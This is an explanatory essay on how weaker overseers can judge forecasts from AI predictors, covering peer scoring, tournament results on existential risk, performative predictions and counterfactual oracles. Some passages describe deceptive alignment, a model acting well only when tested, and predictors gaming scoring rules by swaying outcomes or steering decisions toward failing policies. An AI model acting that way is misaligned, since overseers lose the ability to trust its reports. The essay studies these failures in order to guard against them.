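The scheme works because the last participant has seen more evidence than anyone before her, so her forecast can stand in for the truth. But she has also seen the earlier forecasts, which gives earlier participants a reason to mislead her. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive weakens as more people with independent evidence forecast between an earlier participant and the last one. With enough people in between, honesty is a participant's best strategy if everyone else is honest, all participants start with the same beliefs, and each person's evidence is independent of the others' once the true answer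 is fixed.

The formula gives the number of participants a market needs. Suppose each participant has a private clue that points to the right answer 70% of the time. The market then needs 45 participants after a given person to guarantee that her expectation of the final forecast is within one percentage point of her honest belief. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, it needs 461. Hard questions usually have weak clues, so they require the largest number of independent participants, and those participants are also hardest to find for such questions. Copies of one AI model, or models trained on the same data, don't count because they aren't independent.

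If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything. This is better than the dam example, where the uninformative strategy paid more than honesty, but it doesn't rule out such strategies. The paper proves its results mathematically and leaves tests with real participants to future work.

### Early indicators

Evaluators can also grade a distant forecast by a nearer event. Choice-matching, one of the schemes that Lehmann reviews, combines this with peer scoring. In his example, forecasters predict what share of the world's energy will come from fusion in 2100, and whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Those who give the same answer about 2100 form a group. Each person's reward is a weighted average of her own score on the 2030 question and her group's average score. A sceptic who pretended to be an optimist about 2100 would join a group whose 2030 forecasts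 she thinks are wrong, so she would expect a smaller reward.

Honesty is therefore the best reply only if people believe that the answers to the two questions rise together. A study in Warsaw used the method to ask residents what they would pay for solar panels, with donations to reforestation as the second question. Only 54% of people in a survey expected the answers to rise together, and up to 25% expected one to fall as the other rose.

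An overseer can ask a forecaster how strong the link is. Suppose the forecaster gives the 2030 milestone a 40% chance. It gives fusion a 30% chance of becoming a major energy source by 2100 if the milestone comes on time, and 5% if it doesn't. To be consistent, its overall forecast for 2100 must be

$$0.4\times0.30+0.6\times0.05=0.15.$$

The expected Brier penalty for the 2100 question is $0.15\times0.85=0.1275$ now. Once the milestone is settled, the average falls to

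$$0.4\times0.30\times0.70+0.6\times0.05\times0.95=0.1125.$$

By the forecaster's own figures, knowing the 2030 result will remove only 12% of the uncertainty about 2100, so an indicator can be much less informative than it sounds.

This calculation uses the forecaster's beliefs about the link, which may be wrong. To test the link itself, the overseer needs past cases in which both the near and the distant outcomes are known. She should check whether the distant event was more common after the near one, and whether the forecasters who did best on near events also did best on distant ones, since grading by indicators assumes this. If the true correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.5, she needs about 29 independent forecasters for an 80% chance of detecting it.

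The breast-screening software shows why the second check matters, since its newer version improved on the early outcomes but not on the later ones.

Questions such as human extinction have no past cases to test. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) calls good proxies for such long-run outcomes elusive. It suggests scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgments, including judgments about which questions are informative. This would show whether forecasters agree about an indicator, but they could all be wrong about it.

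### What a weaker overseer can do

An overseer can check forecasts for contradictions however good the predictor is, because the check requires logic and careful reading rather than skill at forecasting. Another AI system can write the related questions needed for the check if the overseer verifies a sample of them. Yuan and colleagues verified 50 groups of questions of each of three kinds and found no mistakes. That result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8% in each kind, because at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no errors one time in 20.

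An evaluator checking a predictor's forecasts for contradictions should ask each question in a separate session, so that the predictor can't adjust one answer to fit another, and should keep some kinds of check secret from the developer. If she finds a contradiction, she has good reason not to trust those forecasts until she knows which one is wrong. If she finds none, she still can't tell whether the predictor is well informed, because a poorly informed one can also give consistent answers.

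Comparing predictors is easy, but the results are harder to interpret. Suppose ten predictors each have a typical error of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the systems learned from similar data. Their forecasts will have a standard deviation of only about 0.45. An evaluator who assumed the errors were independent would conclude that the average forecast is accurate to within about 0.14, when its typical error is really 0.91, only slightly better than a single predictor's. Evaluators can measure how much error the systems share only on questions that have resolved. Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because it proves that at least one predictor is wrong or lacks information that another has.

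Peer scoring is the least suitable of these methods for a weak overseer. She can do the arithmetic, but she can't easily confirm that the participants are independent, that they share the same starting beliefs, or that they haven't settled on an uninformative answer.

Some questions, such as whether a published experiment will replicate, are expensive but possible to answer. Lehmann notes that a proper score still rewards honesty when there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. An overseer with the budget to check five answers in 100 should collect all 100 forecasts first and then choose the five at random. The predictor can't tailor its answers to those five, so it scores best on average by forecasting honestly on all 100.

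## One-off, high-stakes predictions: where track records stop helping

Spot checks work when there are many questions and someone can find out the answers. A government deciding whether to restrict a dangerous technology may have only one question that matters, such as whether it will cause a catastrophe this century, and must decide before anyone knows the answer.

### What one outcome can show

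Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 2% chance, another gives it 20%, and it doesn't happen. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what occurred, 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1 in the first forecaster's favour. An overseer who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now put 55% on the lower one. If the disaster does happen, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.20/0.02, or 10 to 1, but it arrives too late to help. Evidence that strong in the first forecaster's favour would require 12 independent cases with the same pair of forecasts and no disaster in any of them.

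It isn't obvious what "2%" means for an event that can't repeat. A 30% chance of rain describes how often it rains on similar days, but there is no long series of similar decades in which two nuclear powers might go to war. One answer treats the probability as a fair betting price given what the forecaster knows. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* illustrates how much that price can depend on the forecaster by contrasting sports, whose organizers work hard to keep results uncertain, with the question of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who fully understood AI and economics might know the answer to the jobs question almost for certain. A forecast of 30% would then mostly reflect ignorance, and a better-informed predictor could reasonably say 2% or 98%.

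Another answer is to judge the forecast by the forecaster's record on other questions. If about 2% of the events she calls 2% likely happen, her 2% forecast for a nuclear war deserves some trust, but only if the war question resembles the questions in her record. Suppose she gives 2% to 1,000 events and is right about all but ten, which concern new technologies and have a true chance of 20%. About 22 of the 1,000 events should then happen instead of 20, a difference that could easily be due to luck. An overseer who cares about new technologies would see excellent calibration overall and miss a tenfold error in the forecasts on that subject.

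### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to get careful forecasts of such events is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, they refined their forecasts in teams and explained their reasons in writing. They could win prizes for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. For dates after 2030, the accuracy prizes used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's answers.

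Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report the median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction caused by AI. A catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
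| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Waiting will do little to show which group is right. If humanity is still here in 2030, the two groups' extinction forecasts for that year will give a likelihood ratio of 1.0002 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters. Survival to 2100 would give a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

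Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much, despite months of argument and prizes for persuasion. They say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for confirmation when there is little risk of being embarrassed by the outcome. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

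The medians also depend on who took part. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. People who already took the risk seriously may have been more likely to join and to stay.

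Even the format of the question can matter. When a survey asked the public about extinction in odds ("1 in...") instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousandth as large would still be bigger than the gap between the two groups.

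### Did the near-term questions favour either side?

The tournament's designers hoped that accuracy on early questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

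The experts did better on AI, however. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU benchmark | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
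| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If these four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four came from the same surge in AI progress. If they amount to a single test, the evidence is closer to the typical ratio of about 2.8 to 1. Either figure is evidence about who understands the pace of AI progress, and an expert who is right about that can still be wrong that it leads to extinction.

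In other fields, expertise seemed to make people too hopeful. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost \$4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected \$3.50, but it cost \$7.50. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all participants did better than individuals but did not beat the trend formula.

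The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's early accuracy with their long-range forecasts. If the most accurate people had been unusually worried or calm, an overseer could have given their views more weight, but the correlations were all close to zero. A link may still exist, since 38 questions that resolved within about three years are a narrow test of skill at forecasting the next 80 years. More questions resolve in 2030.

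In both groups, the people with the best reciprocal scores, meaning those who best predicted other people's forecasts, gave low estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088% and the top fifth of experts at 0.24%, both far below their groups' medians, but the expert figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well, so the scores may measure how well forecasters know one another.

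### When nobody is left to keep score

Extinction makes scoring impossible in one direction. A forecaster who gave it 0% can collect her prize if humanity survives, and nobody can penalize her if it doesn't. Suppose she believes the chance is $p$ and announces $q$. Her Brier penalty counts only if people survive, so she expects

$$(1-p)\,q^2,$$

which is smallest at $q=0$ whatever she believes. This is the forecaster's dilemma from record-breaking weather, turned upside down. Grading forecasters only after disasters rewards alarmists, and grading them only when there is no disaster rewards people who always say that all is well.

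AI predictors have the same problem in training. Every outcome in the historical record comes from a world in which humanity survived, so training on those outcomes cannot penalize a model for giving extinction a probability of zero. Survivors can score predictions about lesser catastrophes, but few such catastrophes are on record, and the next one may have a different cause.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

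In *low stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Mistakes still happen, especially when conditions change, but retraining corrects them before they add up to much harm.

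He makes this precise. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions between collecting data and using a model retrained on it, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always tries to do what people want, below a constant times

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

If a bad decision costs at most \$1,000, retraining lags by 100 decisions and the constant is 1, the bound on total loss after a million decisions is \$100 million, or \$100 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is \$10 per decision. The bound per decision keeps falling because the total bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions. But if a single decision could cost \$10 trillion, the total bound would exceed the value of everything on Earth, and no amount of further experience would make it useful.

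Mathematicians have proved such bounds only for simpler models. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this. He concedes that the true value of a decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years, in which case training has to use a judgment instead of an outcome. Even when the stakes are low, things could go wrong in thousands of small steps that people don't understand.

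Storm-track forecasting is close to the low-stakes case for the agency that grades it, because more forecasts will follow next week and the agency can replace a bad model. Deciding whether to release a system that might escape human control is at the other extreme. A good average record is not reassuring there, because the first serious error could leave no chance to correct it.

### Good on the graded cases, different on the rare one

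A predictor can build an excellent record on ordinary cases and fail on the one that matters. Suppose it does badly on one kind of question, which makes up a millionth of those it gets. A test of 10,000 questions randomly chosen from the questions it gets has only a 1% chance of including one of that kind. The failure may have an innocent cause, such as the rare case looking unlike anything in the training data, and the predictor may be as confident as usual.

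AI safety researchers also worry about a cause they call deceptive alignment. A model might acquire goals of its own, behave well during testing because this helps it get deployed, and behave differently once the opportunity is large enough. A good track record would then provide no evidence that the model is honest, however many forecasts the overseer grades, because an honest predictor and a deceptive one would produce the same record, giving a likelihood ratio of 1.

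People disagree about how seriously to take this concern. It applies only if the model can tell a test from real use, which may be hard on ordinary questions. But a question about human extinction by 2100 is easy to recognize as one that nobody will grade soon.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Proper scoring rules reward honesty on the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption fails when doctors act on a risk score or people act on a public warning. A predictor trained to get good scores might then learn to influence events.

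In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyse predictions that can affect the outcome they predict. Let $f(q)$ be the chance of the event once the predictor has announced $q$. An announcement is honest if it is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that $f(q)=q$. They call such a $q$ a fixed point.

Suppose that a forecast of a fuel shortage leads some people to hoard, so that $f(q)=0.45+0.25q$. The only fixed point is 60%. The expected Brier penalty has the same form as before,

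$$(q-f)^2+f(1-f),$$

but the forecaster can now change the second term, because her announcement moves $f$. Substituting for $f$ gives

$$0.5q^2-0.65q+0.45,$$

which is smallest at $q=0.65$. A predictor that wants the best score announces 65%. The true chance is then 61.25%, so the forecast is wrong and the shortage is slightly more likely than it would have been after an honest forecast. The predictor gains because pushing the event further from 50% makes it easier to predict.

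The effect can be much larger. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

$$f(q)=q-\tfrac32\,(q-0.1)(q-0.6)(q-0.9).$$

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
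| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three forecasts would be honest. The calm one, a 10% chance of a run, gets the same score as the ruinous one, a 90% chance. A predictor would score best by announcing that a run is certain, because the announcement would make a run almost certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast is sometimes dishonest, and under fairly mild assumptions it almost always is. With two possible outcomes, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the overseer likes, if she can put a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But such a rule is impractical because it has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can bring the best-scoring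 forecast that close to honest.

Changing how the predictor learns works better. If developers repeatedly retrain it to match the outcomes that followed its previous forecast, training never rewards it for influencing those outcomes. In the fuel example, a predictor that starts at 0% moves to 45%, then 56%, then 59%, and settles at 60%. The final forecast is honest, but the starting point can determine which honest forecast the predictor reaches. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% drifts down to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% drifts up to 90% and brings on the run.

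#### The oracle that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to remove the incentive at its source. An oracle in this sense is an AI that can only answer questions. Each time it answers, a random device decides whether to hide the answer. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off, and only then do people read what it wrote. With $I_E=1$ when the answer is hidden and 0 when it isn't, the reward is

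$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $S$ is a proper score, $o$ is the answer and $F$ is the quantity in question. The oracle can earn something only when nobody reads its answer, so it has nothing to gain from influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected value of $F$ in a world where the answer stays hidden.

That world may differ from the real one. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 with the prediction hidden, the network learns to predict 6, and the company makes 7.8 once people read it. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

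This supposed defect is desirable in warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a future risk should be self-negating, because people who read it will try to prevent the disaster. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen without the warning, so its forecast isn't judged wrong if people prevent the disaster.

The scheme grades only the hidden forecasts, so it produces few graded outcomes. If the device hides 1% of answers, 1,000 questions produce ten graded forecasts. For those ten, people don't get the warning, much like patients whose doctors don't see a useful risk score. Nobody would knowingly withhold a forecast of a pandemic. Developers would instead train the oracle on minor questions and hope that it behaves the same way on major ones, so the problem of the rare case remains. The scheme also depends on an automatic grader that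 the oracle can't corrupt. And after an answer is hidden, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might take the second one's influence into account.

#### Conditional forecasts and rival predictors

Sometimes no forecast can be right, because the forecast itself changes the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. If the forecast chance of a wave is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there is no wave. Otherwise it does nothing and the wave comes. A forecaster can avoid this problem by predicting each case separately, with many infections if the government does nothing and few if it acts. Both predictions can be correct whatever the government does.

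But Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary proper scores don't guarantee honesty, because the forecast affects which of its predictions can be checked. Suppose a minister will adopt whichever of two policies the predictor rates more likely to succeed. Policy A would succeed 60% of the time and policy B 5%. If the predictor is honest, the minister picks A and the expected Brier penalty is 0.24. If it says that A has no chance, she picks B, nobody can test the false forecast for A, and the expected penalty falls to 0.0475. A predictor that optimizes only its score would therefore steer her to the policy that will probably fail, because its outcome is easier to predict.

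*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two predictors compete, so that one's gain is the other's loss. If steering the minister towards B makes the outcome easier to predict, it becomes easier for both predictors, so neither gains an advantage. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to influence the choice, and that only such a competition can. In small experiments, predictors trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes even when the environment rewarded it. An overseer could use the method for routine decisions, but scoring the predictors still requires outcomes. For yes-or-no questions, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

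### A predictor with nothing at stake

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, wants to build a predictor that has no preference about outcomes. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal organization with \$40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). One intended use of its design, Scientist AI, is as a guardrail that judges the actions other AI systems propose.

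*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes the design. The training data mark the context of each statement so that a model can distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true". The Predictor learns to estimate the probability of a statement $y$ given information $x$. The target is the probability that Bayes' rule would give from the Predictor's starting assumptions and data. The Predictor can answer directly, or sample several possible explanations and average over them. A separate layer, the scaffold, then releases the answer, withholds it or checks it against a guardrail.

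The central requirement is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. The 65% forecast of a fuel shortage scored well because it changed the outcome, and Scientist AI's training is meant to remove that reward. The paper argues separately that the Predictor's forecasts will be accurate and that its released answers will be safe. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) calls the result a formal safety case, but the paper calls its arguments "semi-formal". Both arguments depend on the trained network coming close enough to the Bayesian ideal.

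Two other papers sympathetic to the project show where more work remains. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the design moves the problem of several self-fulfilling answers from the Predictor to the scaffold. In the bank example, the Predictor could truthfully report that announcing 10% leads to a 10% chance of a run and that announcing 90% leads to a 90% chance. The scaffold still has to choose which to publish. Bengio and colleagues sensibly want the rule for that choice to be written in advance and open to audit, but someone still has to write a good rule. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that the Predictor should be one of several safeguards, with the others partly independent of it, so that a mistake by the Predictor isn't enough to cause a disaster.

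Removing the motive to mislead doesn't supply the missing evidence either. When there are few relevant data, a Bayesian answer depends mostly on the starting assumptions, so two honest predictors could still give 2% and 20% for the same event. A guardrail also has to estimate very small probabilities. If it allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and AI agents propose a million actions a day, it could let through almost one serious harm a day. Checking whether a risk rated at one in a million is actually one in 100,000 would require grading an enormous number of cases. The design would still be a real advance if it works, because errors caused by missing evidence are much easier to manage than deception.

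### Breaking the event into steps

An overseer who can't grade a forecast of catastrophe may be able to grade parts of it. Hadshar quotes an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that covers the period to 2070. He gives a 65% chance that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act strategically with advanced abilities. Given that, he puts the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80%. He gives 40% to its being much harder to build safe versions than attractive but unsafe ones, and 65% to some of the unsafe ones then seeking power in ways that do over \$1 trillion of damage. The product is

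$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\approx0.14.$$

Long before any disaster, observers will be able to see whether the first two steps have come true, and laboratory experiments provide evidence about the third. If the first two come true, the estimate should rise to 26%. People who disagree about the overall estimate can also find out which step they disagree about.

Small errors multiply, though. If every step is too high by a quarter, the true product is about 5.5%. If every step is too low by the same factor, it is 33%. A chain also covers only one route to disaster, so the product may be low only because the chain's author overlooked other routes. And nobody can grade the prediction for the last step in time, because that step is the catastrophe.

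A follow-up survey to the tournament offers a rough test of how much the early steps matter. Participants estimated how likely extinction would be by 2100 if AI that could replace human workers arrived by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before, so most of their disagreement is about what happens after such AI arrives.

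In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The worried group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. To move a consistent sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, an event would have to be about 200 times as likely in worlds heading for catastrophe as in other worlds. Few events that could happen by 2030 would be such strong evidence, but a series of smaller surprises could have the same effect if they are independent.

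### Extrapolating from frequent failures

Engineers use extreme-value statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of smaller ones. This branch of mathematics shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow a few regular patterns. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies the same idea to AI systems that will answer far more questions once deployed than anyone can test beforehand.

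For each test question, the researchers estimated the probability $p$ that the model would respond in a particular harmful way. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the important quantity is the largest one and how it grows with the number of questions. They found that $-\ln(-\ln p)$ for the largest probability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. Suppose the worst of 1,000 questions has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the failure, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The tenfold increase in questions has multiplied $-\ln p$ by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, a developer who has tested only 10,000 questions could predict that the worst of 100,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of a million about 1 in 60.

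Their forecasts stayed accurate for up to a thousand times the number of questions they had tested, on behaviours that included help with dangerous chemistry. Such forecasting is the most practical of the remedies for rare failures, because evaluators can check each forecast once the larger number of questions arrives.

The method assumes that the test questions are a fair sample of those the system will meet, and that rare failures are more extreme versions of common ones. Suppose instead that one question in 100,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the failure. A test of 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of including that phrase, and otherwise gives no sign of the problem. These assumptions would also fail if the system behaved differently when it recognized a test, or if users deliberately looked for its weaknesses. The method also needs a large supply of similar questions, so it can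 estimate how often a predictor will make a certain kind of mistake, but not whether a single forecast of a war is right.

### Decisions that don't need the exact number

Often the overseer doesn't need to know who is right. Suppose a disaster would cost \$10 trillion and a safety measure would halve its probability $p$. If the measure costs \$1 billion, it is worthwhile when

$$\tfrac12\,p\times\$10\text{ trillion}>\$1\text{ billion},$$

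which means when $p$ is above 0.02%. The tournament's median forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2.13% and 12%, so both groups should support it. If the measure costs \$200 billion, the threshold is 4%, and the disagreement matters again.

The participants' choices followed this logic. When asked how to divide an extra \$10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers among different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. They differed when asked to imagine starting from nothing with \$50 billion, and in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second for that question. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI safety was underfunded at the time, even though they considered the risk small.

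This approach works when all the credible forecasts fall on the same side of the threshold, and it is weakest for the smallest probabilities. If rewording a question can lower an estimate a millionfold, multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny probability can justify almost any action or none. Safety measures can also create their own dangers, whose probabilities are just as hard to check.

### Regulators who never see the proof

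Regulators routinely act on unverified probabilities, so it might seem unfair to demand more of forecasts about AI. For example, they certify airliners before flight records could show that catastrophic system failures are rare enough. Aviation rules require these failures to be so improbable that engineers usually put the rate at less than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

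This is a good argument against making governments wait for proof before acting on a catastrophic risk, but a weaker one for trusting an AI's prediction that the risk is low. Engineers reach failure probabilities of one in a billion by testing components until they break and using backup systems whose failures are close to independent. They also know a great deal about how metal cracks and pumps wear out. Nobody can yet take apart a large neural network and test its pieces in this way, and a second network trained on similar data may fail together with the first. Unlike a pump, a network may also behave better when it is being tested.

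Even so, the calculations for aircraft have sometimes been badly wrong. Regulators found out from crashes, grounded the fleet and made the manufacturer fix the fault. The system can survive such mistakes because after each crash there are still people to investigate it and other aircraft to make safer.
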